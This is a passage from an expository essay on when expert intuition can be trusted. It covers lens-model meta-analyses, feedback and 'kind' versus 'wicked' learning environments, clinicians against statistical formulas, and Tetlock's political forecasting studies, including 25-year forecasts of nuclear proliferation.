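Most of the people in Karelaia and Hogarth's data were novices, and most of the tasks gave them a chance to learn. Kaufmann and colleagues wanted to know how accurate people are without feedback, which they consider closer to everyday professional life, so they excluded studies in which judges received feedback or practised the task. The remaining 31 studies covered 49 tasks, with a mean achievement of 0.39, or 0.45 after correcting for measurement error. The uncorrected averages for four fields were as follows.

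| Field | Achievement (r_a) | Matching (G) | Consistency (R_s) | Predictability (R_e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Education | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Medicine | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Business | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

*A meta-analysis of judgment achievement as defined by the lens model equation* (Kaufmann and Athanasou, 2009), an earlier analysis of a slightly different set of studies, also found the lowest achievement in psychology, at 0.22.

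Predictability is almost the same in all four fields, so at first sight the environment doesn't explain these differences. Psychology stands out only for its poor matching, and Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that judges in psychology may need to learn more about which cues matter. The contrast is greater for psychology's experts alone, who seem to have failed at a quite predictable task, with predictability of 0.80, matching of 0.17 and achievement of 0.10.

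However, the estimate of 0.80 is probably much too high. It comes from four studies, one of polygraph examiners and three of professionals who predicted violence by prison inmates or psychiatric patients. One of the violence studies used 17 cues for 33 inmates, and the other two used 19 cues for 40 patients. With that many cues and so few cases, a regression would produce an R_e of about 0.7 even if every cue were a random number. The standard correction for overfitting would reduce 0.80 to roughly 0.5. Overfitting would also lead to poor matching, because no psychologist could share weights that partly reflect chance patterns in a sample of 40 patients. Unless the original researchers used fewer cues in their regressions or had already corrected for overfitting, the table does not show that violence is as predictable as reading scores. The teachers' study, with five cues and 118 children,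 is much less vulnerable to this problem.

Predictability also varies too much within a profession for one figure to describe it. In business, 13 executives, managers and sales staff achieved 0.75 when they predicted how many advertising pages *Time* magazine would sell, while 38 professional security analysts achieved 0.12 when they predicted returns on securities. Both results fit Kahneman and Klein's account well, since competition among investors removes predictable patterns from share prices and has no equivalent in a magazine's advertising sales.

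### Is the condition circular?

If Kahneman and Klein call firefighting a valid environment because commanders judge fires well, and politics an invalid one because forecasters judge it badly, their first condition is circular and can't explain why experts judge well in some fields and badly in others.

One passage of Kahneman and Klein's article is open to this objection. They admit that an environment's validity is not always easy to determine, and give the example of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts. Nobody could be sure of the result when Tetlock began. But his experts consistently failed to make better long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, which, they write, "suggests that the problem is in the environment".

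This inference is weak on its own, because their theory allows two explanations for failure: either the environment contains no valid cues, or the experts have not had an adequate opportunity to learn them. The second explanation fits the fire chiefs at the oil pumping station, who did not know what to do, although the consultants who arrived later saw it at once. Kahneman and Klein argue that the first explanation is usually the better one, because people are good at finding simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback, and because studies comparing clinicians with statistical formulas have not shown the clinicians missing a highly valid cue. But someone who forecasts events many years ahead gets neither rapid feedback nor many attempts, so this argument does not apply to long-term forecasting, where they most need it.

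The better reply is to measure validity without looking at the experts. R_e does this because its regression uses only the cues and the outcomes. A researcher could take the records of several thousand newborns, fit a statistical model to half of them, and see how well it predicts infection in the other half. If it predicts well, the environment contains valid cues, even if every nurse is bad at spotting them. Validity and expert skill are then measured separately, so researchers can test whether skill depends on validity.

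R_e measures the predictability of the environment only if the outcome is not itself an expert's opinion. In one of the medical studies that Kaufmann and colleagues include, 13 physicians rated the severity of heart failure in 30 patient profiles, and the researchers scored these ratings against a single physician's judgment. In another, the standard for 40 general practitioners was a guideline expert's view of when to prescribe an antidepressant. In studies like these, R_e measures how predictable the chosen expert is, so it would be high if that expert consistently followed a mistaken rule.

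The model must also predict cases that the researcher did not use to build it, or it may only be fitting noise, as in the studies of violence. If it meets both requirements, its accuracy is a lower bound on environmental validity. The true figure may be higher, because the researcher may have left out a useful cue or combined the cues in the wrong way. A model of infection in newborns based on the nursing textbooks of the 1980s would have omitted some of the signs that Crandall and Getchell-Reiter later learned from nurses, so it would have made the environment look less predictable than it was.

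Karelaia and Hogarth's results suggest that such omissions are common but usually have a modest effect. C averaged 0.17 for expert judges and 0.03 for novices. It was also higher when judges had to identify the cues themselves than when the researcher supplied them. Experts therefore seem to use some real information that the linear models lack. At the experts' average predictability and consistency, a C of 0.17 accounts for about 0.06 of their total achievement of 0.49.

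Expert performance is therefore still useful evidence about an environment's validity, but mainly when experts perform well. If they repeatedly predict better than chance and better than any available model, there must be valid cues that the models don't use, which raises the lower bound on validity. If experts and models both fail, the environment may be unpredictable, or both may have used the wrong cues.

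Showing that validity is low requires some further reason to expect predictions to fail. For share prices, the argument about competition between investors provides one. For political history, Kahneman and Klein imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have gone very differently, and nobody can say how. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that span decades, since tiny causes that no one can observe may have enormous effects, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt a forecast of next year's election.

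Records can sometimes also set an upper limit on how accurate predictions can be. If many pairs of infants have identical charts, but one of each pair falls ill while the other stays healthy, no nurse or model could reliably tell from the charts which one would fall ill. This limit applies only to predictions made from the charts, since a nurse beside the infants may notice a difference that nobody wrote down.

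## Practice, feedback and misleading experience

Even where valid cues exist, a person has to learn them. Kahneman and Klein's second condition concerns how many cases the person has dealt with, how varied they were, and what she found out about them afterwards.

### How much practice, and of what kind

Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need 10,000 hours to acquire their skills, but add that most skills take less. A child learns to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of either. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note similar estimates for music and medicine, though some chess players have become grandmasters in only 3,000 hours. They also point out that such estimates are flawed because researchers count the hours only of people who are already experts. People with little natural ability tend to give up early, so the estimates reflect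 how long gifted people took, not how long an average person would need.

Practice also has to include new kinds of cases. A doctor who spends 10,000 hours on elementary complaints will stop improving long before the end. The psychologist Anders Ericsson recommends "deliberate practice", in which people work on tasks chosen because they are unfamiliar and will matter later. Ordinary work doesn't reliably provide this, as the fire chiefs at the oil pumping station discovered. Kahneman and Klein think fire commanders make up for some gaps in their experience by imagining fires and discussing them with colleagues.

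### Tomorrow's rain and next year's recruit

Weather forecasters have almost ideal feedback. A forecaster who predicts rain for the next 24 hours knows the next day whether she was right. "Rain" means the same thing every time, and her forecast has no effect on the weather. At one forecast a day, she will see about 3,650 results in ten years. Larrick and Feiler report that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained about 90% of the time.

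A manager who hires five people a year will see 50 results in ten years. Each result takes months or years to arrive, and whether an employee has "done well" is partly a matter of opinion. An employee's performance also depends on their boss and colleagues, so the manager can't easily trace a success back to his own judgment. Worst of all, he never finds out how the people he rejected would have performed. If 80% of his hires do well, he may think he is a good judge of character. But if 80% of the rejected applicants would have done well too, choosing at random would have been as successful.

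The same professional can get good feedback on one task and bad feedback on another. A psychotherapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark, but may never learn how the patient is doing five years later. Kahneman and Klein think that ample feedback on short-term judgments can make professionals too confident about long-term ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

Delaying feedback may be especially harmful to the kind of learning that produces intuition. *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (2025) compared two sorting tasks. In one, an item belonged to the category if it met two conditions, a rule that people could put into words. In the other, they had to combine two features in a way that is hard to describe. In one experiment, deferring feedback reduced accuracy from 82% to 70% on the hard-to-describe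 task, but only from 75% to 72% on the task with a clear rule.

This fits the idea that people can keep an explicit rule in mind until the result arrives, whereas an unspoken impression fades. However, the researchers excluded 11 people who had failed to learn, nine of whom had received delayed feedback, including six on the task with the clear rule. Delay therefore probably impaired learning more than these averages suggest, and the difference between the tasks may have been smaller. The study also tested delays only in a laboratory task, while a manager may have to wait a year for feedback.

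### The doctor who spread typhoid

People can learn the wrong lesson even from plentiful, clear feedback. The medical writer Lewis Thomas told the story of a physician at a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who became known for diagnosing typhoid fever before anyone else could. The physician believed that the tongue's appearance was a reliable sign of the disease, so he went from patient to patient feeling their tongues. The patients he picked out did develop typhoid, because he was infecting them with his unwashed hands.

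Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015, *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*). In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links outcomes to the judgments they should confirm or correct.

This anecdote can't establish how often this happens, but it reveals a gap in the requirement that feedback be "rapid and unequivocal". The doctor's feedback was unequivocal and came within weeks, but his examination caused the outcome he was predicting. Nothing he saw on his rounds would have corrected him, because each new case seemed to confirm his skill. He could have discovered the mistake by writing down predictions for some patients without touching them.

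Feedback can also be false. *Influence of biased feedback on performance in a Vernier discrimination task* (2023) describes experiments in which people judged whether one line was slightly to the left or right of another. Misleading feedback made them worse at judging small offsets but not large ones, presumably because they could see the large ones clearly enough to ignore the feedback. Earlier experiments had given conflicting results, and one found no effect. If the pattern is real, false feedback does the most harm in difficult cases, where people most need feedback.

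### Where people learn and where they use what they learned

Hogarth and colleagues later defined kind and wicked environments more precisely. They distinguish the setting where a person learns a relationship from the setting where the person applies it. An environment is kind if what people experience where they learn the relationship matches what they will meet where they apply it, apart from random error, and wicked if the two differ systematically. They illustrate six cases with the example of a manager who hires people by their test scores.

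In the first case, the test predicted past employees' performance exactly, and it will do the same for new ones. In the second, the test predicted performance only roughly, so the manager will make mistakes. Hogarth and colleagues still call this environment kind because the mistakes are random.

The remaining four cases are wicked:

- The manager has hired only people who scored above 10, so he has no information about how lower scorers would perform.
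- The local university has lowered its admission standards and no longer produces highly qualified applicants. The manager doesn't know this and assumes that the applicants are as good as before.
- High scorers get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which improves their performance. The manager gives the test credit for what the mentors did, much as the typhoid doctor gave credit to his eye for tongues.
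- The manager judges people by something unrelated to performance, such as their looks.

The last case seems different from the others. If looks have nothing to do with performance, the manager is using an invalid cue, and representative experience would not make it valid. The case fails Kahneman and Klein's first condition rather than their second. The other three wicked cases can arise even when the test is good.

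Prediction can still be hard in a kind environment. Hogarth and colleagues note that a manager with a very noisy test may predict worse than one who has simply never seen low scorers. They also call kindness necessary for accurate intuition, which is a little too strong, since people who know how their experience is distorted can sometimes correct for it.

### What more experience can and cannot correct

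Suppose test scores and job performance have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants, and the manager hires everyone with an above-average score. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the correlation among his employees will be only about 0.33, because they all come from the upper half of the scores.

After 25 hires, chance could easily put the correlation he observes anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. After 10,000 hires, it would very probably be between 0.31 and 0.35. The additional experience reduces the random error but not the systematic one, so he becomes surer of a figure that is wrong for applicants in general, and he might drop a useful test. But 0.33 is the right figure if he only wants to use the test to choose among high scorers, so whether the same experience is kind or wicked can depend on what he uses it for.

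A statistician who knew the cutoff and the spread of scores among all applicants could work back from 0.33 to 0.5. People rarely make such corrections. According to Hogarth and colleagues, they tend to assume that the cases they have seen are like the ones they will meet, partly because this is easy and partly because it is often unclear how to adjust for missing cases.

Shopkeepers face a similar problem. If a shop has coats left at the end of the month, the owner knows exactly how many customers wanted one. If it sells out, she knows only that demand was at least as large as her stock. Larrick and Feiler report an experiment in which people who learned about demand from sales like these underestimated it, even though they had been taught the basics of managing stock and had an incentive to be accurate.

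Knowing that one's information is selective may not be enough either. In *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, Zhao (2026) mathematically models ideal reasoners who learn from selected records of other people's decisions. Under certain conditions they eventually reach the truth, but if they are even slightly wrong about how the records were selected, their errors can persist indefinitely.

The learner's own choices can also determine which outcomes they see. Suppose that half of every university's graduates do well at a firm, and the firm hires one graduate from each of 100 universities. About 50 do badly, and the firm never hires from those universities again. It hires a second graduate from each of the other 50, and half of these do well. In the firm's records, the success rate is now zero for 50 universities, 50% for 25 and 100% for 25. The average is 37.5%, although the true rate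 is 50% at every university. The average is too low because the second hires corrected some of the firm's overly good impressions, but the firm made no further hires that could correct its overly bad ones. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

The firm calculated its averages correctly and had no prejudice against any university. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) points out that even unbiased processing of information can produce biased beliefs if early results determine what the learner samples next. An observer who saw only the firm's opinions might wrongly blame them on prejudice.

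People do sometimes escape this trap. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) asked people to draw balls from two bags that, unknown to them, contained the same mixture of colours. The computer first showed everyone 12 draws from one bag and four from the other, which led people, on average, to believe that the bags differed. They then made 84 draws of their own and saw results only for the bag they chose. One colour won points in one experiment (300 people) and lost points in the other (301 people).

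The false belief faded when people were playing for gains, and also when losses were common. When losses were rare, people still thought at the end that the bags differed by about seven percentage points, compared with nine at the start. They seldom had a bad result, so they had little reason to try the other bag. The experiment is better evidence that selective experience can preserve a false belief than it is for Vanlooy and colleagues' conclusion that false beliefs last longer when people are trying to avoid harm. The corresponding group playing for gains ended with a believed difference of four points, and a gap of three points between groups of about 150 people could easily be due to chance.

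### Do people learn from results?

So far we have assumed that good feedback produces learning. Psychologists have tested this in many laboratory studies. A literature search done for the Brunswik Society's annotated bibliography (2022) found 315 references. In a typical study, a person sees the values of a few cues, predicts a number, sees the correct number and moves on to the next case.

Karelaia and Hogarth also analysed learning in their collection of lens model studies. Over an average of 103 practice trials, people's accuracy, measured as a correlation, rose by 0.18 from a starting point of 0.41. Karelaia and Hogarth then compared several kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback gives the correct answer after each judgment, cognitive feedback shows people how much weight they have been giving each cue, and task information shows them how the cues relate to the outcome. The table shows the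 effect of each on skill, measured as the product of matching and consistency.

| Feedback | Number of tasks | Skill in first block of trials | Gain by last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcome | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Cognitive | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

People who saw the correct answers improved less than people who got no feedback. Much of this difference may be due to their starting skill, since people who begin with less skill have more room to improve. After adjusting for starting levels and other differences between the studies, Karelaia and Hogarth found no reliable benefit from outcome or cognitive feedback. Task information increased the gain in skill by about 0.1 but had no clear effect on the gain in accuracy, so even this benefit is less certain than it appears in the table.

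This looks like a serious problem for Kahneman and Klein's requirement of prompt, clear feedback. Part of the explanation is that a single result is a poor guide in an uncertain environment. A good poker player who changed her strategy after every lost hand would get worse. Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier research in which outcome feedback helped with simple tasks but not with complex, uncertain ones, and sometimes hindered learning.

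The comparison also has weaknesses. Only ten tasks had no feedback, and the tasks differed in many other ways. The starting level is the average for the first block of trials, so it includes anything people learned during that block. If outcome feedback helped quickly, some of its benefit would appear as a higher starting level rather than as a gain.

The cues in the laboratory learning studies were also unusual, because only 8% of the studies had cues that overlapped much. In real life cues tend to overlap, as when a sick infant has a swollen belly, poor colour and little energy all at once. Practice seemed to help most when the overlap was high. Average skill with highly overlapping cues was 0.83 in tasks that allowed learning and 0.46 in those that did not, while with unrelated cues it was almost the same in both. These figures compare different studies, with only about a dozen tasks in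 each of the high-overlap groups, but they suggest that the typical experiment was poorly suited to detecting the benefits of experience.

People were slow to learn from the 100 trials, even though the trials contained the information they needed. That is few trials compared with a career, and a weather forecaster would make as many daily forecasts in about three months. But the experimental tasks were fairly predictable, and many had only two or three cues. If two unrelated cues are equally important and together have a correlation of 0.82 with the outcome, the average for the learning tasks, then each has a correlation of about 0.58 with it. A statistician could estimate both quite well from 100 cases.

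In some professions, 100 cases is a lot of experience. A manager who hires five people a year needs 20 years to see that many, and the outcomes he sees are late, vague and limited to the people he hired. The laboratory results are therefore a serious warning about his intuition, but much weaker evidence against the intuition of a forecaster or a nurse, who sees thousands of cases, often with overlapping cues. The studies suggest that people learn inefficiently from outcome feedback over the first hundred or so cases. They don't show that it stays useless over thousands, or that people could develop skill without it.

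### Making experience kinder

Simulations can improve learning by giving people better experience. Hogarth and Soyer gave people probability problems that most people get wrong, and let them watch a simulation produce one outcome after another. For example, suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 80% of those who have it but also wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. Only about one in 13 people who test positive has the disease, though many people would guess that most do. Someone who watched a long series of simulated positive results would see the true proportion. Hogarth and colleagues report that after such simulations, people gave quite accurate answers and were confident in them.

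This suggests that people can learn well from representative experience. But whoever writes the simulation must already know the probabilities, so it can help people understand a process that somebody else has worked out, but it can't help them find out which applicants will succeed.

Simulators also let people fail with little harm. Larrick and Feiler compare a kind environment to a video game, in which a player who misses a jump to a distant platform can immediately try again. Pilots can practise emergencies in a flight simulator without risking anyone's life. This removes the main reason for the hot stove effect, which is that trying a bad option again usually does some harm.

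Organisations can also collect results that people would otherwise miss. Emergency room doctors rarely find out what happened to their patients, who go home or move to another ward. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay on Hogarth's book, suggests sending doctors these outcomes and giving them time to review them. The essay argues that whether learning is kind depends on how people learn, not on their field, so doctors and even investors can make their own learning kinder. Investors, for instance, can write down their reasons for each decision before they know the result. This advice is sensible, but the essay does not test it. A decision journal also can't create valid cues, so an investor who keeps one may learn only that his stock picks were luck.

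Learning what the rejected option would have produced does not always correct a bias. *Transmission of social bias through observational learning* (2024) describes an experiment in which 339 people watched others choose between members of two groups, with a strong bias towards one group. Some observers saw only the reward from the chosen person, while others also saw what the unchosen person would have given. Both sets came to prefer the favoured group, and the extra information made no detectable difference. They had apparently learned from the choices as well as from the rewards.

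A hiring manager could get some of the missing information by occasionally hiring low scorers at random, but this may be expensive. Learning from other people's experience is often easier. The training programme for intensive care nurses did this by teaching cues, which are a form of task information. Larrick and Feiler make the same point about medicine as a whole, where students start with what earlier doctors found out, then practise using it with feedback from an experienced doctor.

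Learning from others saves novices much trial and error, but it also teaches them the profession's mistakes. Doctors practised bloodletting for centuries and taught it to their students. A student whose teacher approved of his bloodletting would have received prompt and clear but wrong feedback.

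## Why experts fail at clinical and political prediction

By the early 1990s, two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts, partly because they had studied different kinds of experts. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, pointed out that decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied people whose subject matter is stable, such as physicists. He reviewed the evidence by profession and, according to Kahneman and Klein, found real expertise among livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts and chess masters. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors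 and intelligence analysts.

Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some parts of their work well and others badly. An auditor may be good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think most professions have it.

Shanteau then looked for features that separate the tasks experts do well from those they do badly.

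| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| The object of judgment is static | It changes |
| Decisions concern things | Decisions concern behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree |
| Problems are more predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Tasks repeat | Tasks are unique |
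| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem breaks into parts | It does not |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Shanteau's lists include both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, predictability and the chance to learn from feedback. But the features usually come together, so we can't tell from the lists which of them matter. A grain inspector's work has nearly all the favourable features, while a psychiatrist's has very few. A static object can't be essential, since weather forecasters do well even though the weather constantly changes. Some of the features may also be results of expertise rather than causes. For example, decision aids are common in insurance because insurers already know a lot about risk. Shanteau accepted that a field could move from the unfavourable column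 to the favourable one as it improved.

### Clinicians against formulas

Clinical psychologists are on that list largely because of Paul Meehl's 1954 book, which Kahneman read in the army. It covered about 20 studies, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the clinicians, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). Meehl had scored one study as a win for the clinicians, but it contained a statistical error and should have counted as a tie.

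The formulas were often crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders released on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each, such as the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who also made predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, whereas the count produced a prediction for every offender.

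In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. The counsellors had each student's aptitude score, high school grades, several personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home life, and an interview. A formula that used only the aptitude score and high school grades matched the counsellors for women and did better for men.

A 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia produced a much larger gap. Psychiatrists at a hospital predicted how well each of 343 patients would do. They put about 45% of the patients in the right category, while a scale that added up 30 ratings from the patients' histories and examinations put about 81% in the right one. Many of the ratings were themselves clinicians' impressions, including some fairly speculative ones about the patient's character, so the scale replaced clinicians only in combining what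 they had observed. The hospital's own staff judged the results, which should have helped the psychiatrists if it made any difference.

Meehl's book alarmed clinicians and prompted many more comparisons between clinicians and formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) is the largest collection, covering 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 63 studies, the two methods were about equal in 65, and the clinicians were clearly better in eight. (Grove and Meehl's earlier count was 64, 64 and eight.) "Clearly better" meant a difference at least about as large as 60% correct against 50%. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

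A 10% advantage is modest, and nearly half the studies found little or no difference. The result is striking because the clinicians so rarely won, even though they had all the formula's information and more in most of the studies, and never had less. Grove and Meehl looked for a field where clinicians might have a reliable advantage, but the eight studies that favored clinicians had nothing obvious in common. Training and experience made little difference to how clinicians compared with formulas.

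Grove and his colleagues left out studies that let clinicians decline the hardest cases while the formula had to predict them all. Otherwise, the clinicians might have won only because their cases were easier. This made the comparison fair but somewhat artificial, since recognizing that a case fits no familiar pattern is also a skill, and Klein thinks it is one of the marks of a real expert. A clinician who is no better than a formula over a whole caseload could still be useful for identifying cases where the formula shouldn't be trusted.

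In Meehl's well-known example of when to overrule a formula, the formula correctly gives a 90% chance that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone would overrule the formula in that case, but clinicians also see exceptions where there are none. If overruling the formula usually helped, the clinicians in these studies should have used their additional information to make better predictions, and mostly they didn't.

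### When formulas have the advantage

Kahneman and Klein think people do much worse than formulas when the available cues are weak, and they don't take these results to show that clinicians are stupid.

First, weak cues are hard to find. Suppose a fact about a patient has a correlation of 0.1 with a later suicide attempt. In 100 cases, chance alone typically moves the observed correlation by about 0.1 in either direction, so even a clinician who remembered every case couldn't tell whether the fact was predictive, though a statistician with 2,000 records could. A cue with a correlation of 0.6 would usually be obvious to both after a few dozen cases.

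The second is that people use cues inconsistently, while a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. Kahneman and Klein attribute much of the formulas' advantage to this consistency. They give approving personal loans as an example of a job that formulas should do, because few borrowers default and the signs that one will are faint. Lenders have largely replaced loan officers with formulas, and the decisions are now faster, cheaper and less affected by the applicant's race or sex.

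But inconsistency alone doesn't explain why formulas should do especially well where cues are weak. In Tucker's equation, a judge who weighs the cues correctly but has a consistency of 0.8 achieves 80% of the ideal formula's correlation with the outcome, whatever the environment. Her correlation is 0.18 lower than the formula's if the formula's is 0.9, but only 0.06 lower if it is 0.3. For the formula's relative advantage to grow as cues weaken, people must also become less consistent or worse at choosing cues. Karelaia and Hogarth's field studies gave some support for a drop in consistency, but their much larger set of laboratory studies gave almost none. And since most of the tasks that Grove and his colleagues collected were noisy or complex, we can't use their collection to test whether formulas do relatively better on such tasks than on others. There is very strong evidence that formulas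 usually match or beat people on noisy tasks, but weaker evidence that noise is the reason.

Kahneman and Klein also expect formulas to do better at the opposite extreme, where a task is so predictable that a person's only mistakes are lapses of attention. Their example is automatic trains at airports. A driver who does the right thing 99.9% of the time will still make a mistake about once every thousand stops, while a machine that follows a correct rule needn't make any.

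Between these extremes are many tasks for which nobody can build a good formula. Kahneman and Klein list five requirements: confidence that the list of variables is adequate, an outcome that someone can measure reliably, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. Parole boards and lenders can often meet these requirements, but a commander at a burning warehouse can't, so the success of formulas in the clinic is not a reason to take decisions away from him. Someone also has to watch for changes that make a good formula obsolete, but people who supervise machines tend to become passive and less alert.

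### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock asked a similar question about people who comment on politics and economics for a living. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, describes a project that ran for almost 20 years. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), a later article by Tetlock and his colleagues, reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Press accounts often give about 82,000, probably because each question asked for three probabilities.

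Collins explains the method in *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book. Experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For example, a country's economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock then scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether things that an expert calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the expert gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Both are necessary, because someone who always gives the historical average can be well calibrated but unable to tell one case from another.

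Tetlock compared specialists' predictions with those of experts from other fields who answered the same questions, and with those of simple rules. The specialists had trouble doing better than the outsiders. When predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, they also had trouble doing better than a rule that assumes things will happen as often as they have in the past. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that more sophisticated statistical models did much better than the experts. The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily, did better on both of his measures of accuracy than those he called hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything.

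Tetlock has rejected many reviewers' conclusion that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), he, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues write that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. In the 2005 book, Berkeley undergraduates who had read only short briefings did clearly worse than the experts. The format of the questions also hid some of what experts know. Someone who knows nothing about economics might guess that a country will grow by 15% next year, but he can infer from the three options that the answer is probably around 2%.

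### Is politics unpredictable, or are the experts bad at predicting it?

Tetlock's study can't support the conclusion Kahneman and Klein drew from it, that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible". Most of its questions concerned events one, three or five years ahead, and Tetlock and his colleagues now say that it had no data bearing directly on whether longer forecasts are futile. The people the specialists failed to beat were highly educated professionals working outside their own subjects, not the "untrained readers of newspapers" whom Kahneman and Klein describe. The two groups could both have had some skill, so the specialists' failure to do better is weak evidence that forecasting is impossible.

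Larrick and Feiler use an example from sport to show how this kind of comparison can mislead. Scouts for American football teams are skilled. The college players they rate more highly tend to have better careers, and any team's scouts would beat a group of novices. But no team reliably chooses better than the others, because all have invested in the same expertise. Someone who compared the teams only with each other would therefore see a pattern that looks exactly like luck.

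The statistical models are a more serious problem for Kahneman and Klein's conclusion. A model that extrapolates recent trends can do well only if the recent past contains information about the near future. The models' success therefore shows that valid cues existed, at least for some of the questions, and that the experts either missed them or made their forecasts worse by adding their own ideas. Kahneman and Klein explain clinicians' failures this way, and the same explanation would have been better for the political experts too. Political forecasting over a few years seems to have low validity rather than none.

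Better evidence came from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the set-up. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Most questions were about events more than a month but less than a year away. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, so nobody could do well just by predicting near-certain events. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

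The project found that forecasting can be taught. *Developing expert political judgment* by Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reports that less than an hour of training made people's forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than a control group's, with an effect in all four years. The project also identified its best forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, and worked to develop their skill. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes this as a key feature of the project's approach. It could work only if accuracy on past questions predicts accuracy on future ones. If the world were unpredictable over these periods, past accuracy would be luck, which does not persist.

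The tournament's results fit Kahneman and Klein's general theory better than they fit what the two said about politics. The tournament gave people many questions, clear answers within a year, and a score, none of which television commentators get. It showed that careful people can predict political events some months ahead. But the results are weak evidence about intuition, because forecasters didn't have to rely on their first impressions. They could look things up, work out how often similar events had happened before, argue with teammates and revise their numbers as news came in.

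### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few of his experts about the more distant future, without expecting much. In 1988 and 1997 he asked how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about border changes, including successful secessions. The last forecasts could not be scored until 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues published the results in 2023.

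They used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 90% to something that happens scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it doesn't happen, she scores 0.81. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged a score of 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057, where lower is better. Someone who always gave every country a 0% chance would have scored about 0.08. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. So the specialists weren't just warning about everything, as people whose careers depend on a danger might be tempted to do.

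Specialists had no advantage in predicting border changes. They averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, and accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast with distance as it did for nuclear weapons. But both groups did better than a rule that used the true frequency of border changes over the period, which nobody could have known in 1997, so border changes were partly predictable. If Tetlock had only compared specialists with the others, he might have concluded that border changes were unpredictable too.

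Forecasters also had to handle the way risk accumulates. If an event has a probability f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T.

A 10% chance in each five-year period becomes a 41% chance over 25 years. People whose first estimate was 10% or more usually didn't raise it enough for the longer periods, as though anchored to their first number. The nuclear specialists' estimates came closest to the formula.

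The study has serious weaknesses, which it acknowledges. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The probability scale had no steps between 0 and 10%, so about two-thirds of answers were zero. The researchers had deliberately chosen things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance. The nuclear result also depends on India, Pakistan and North Korea. The main statistical test treats each combination of country, starting year and time period as a separate case, which gives 126 cases. The event happened in only ten of these, and five of the ten were Pakistan, so a group of specialists who happened to be right about Pakistan would be counted as right several times.

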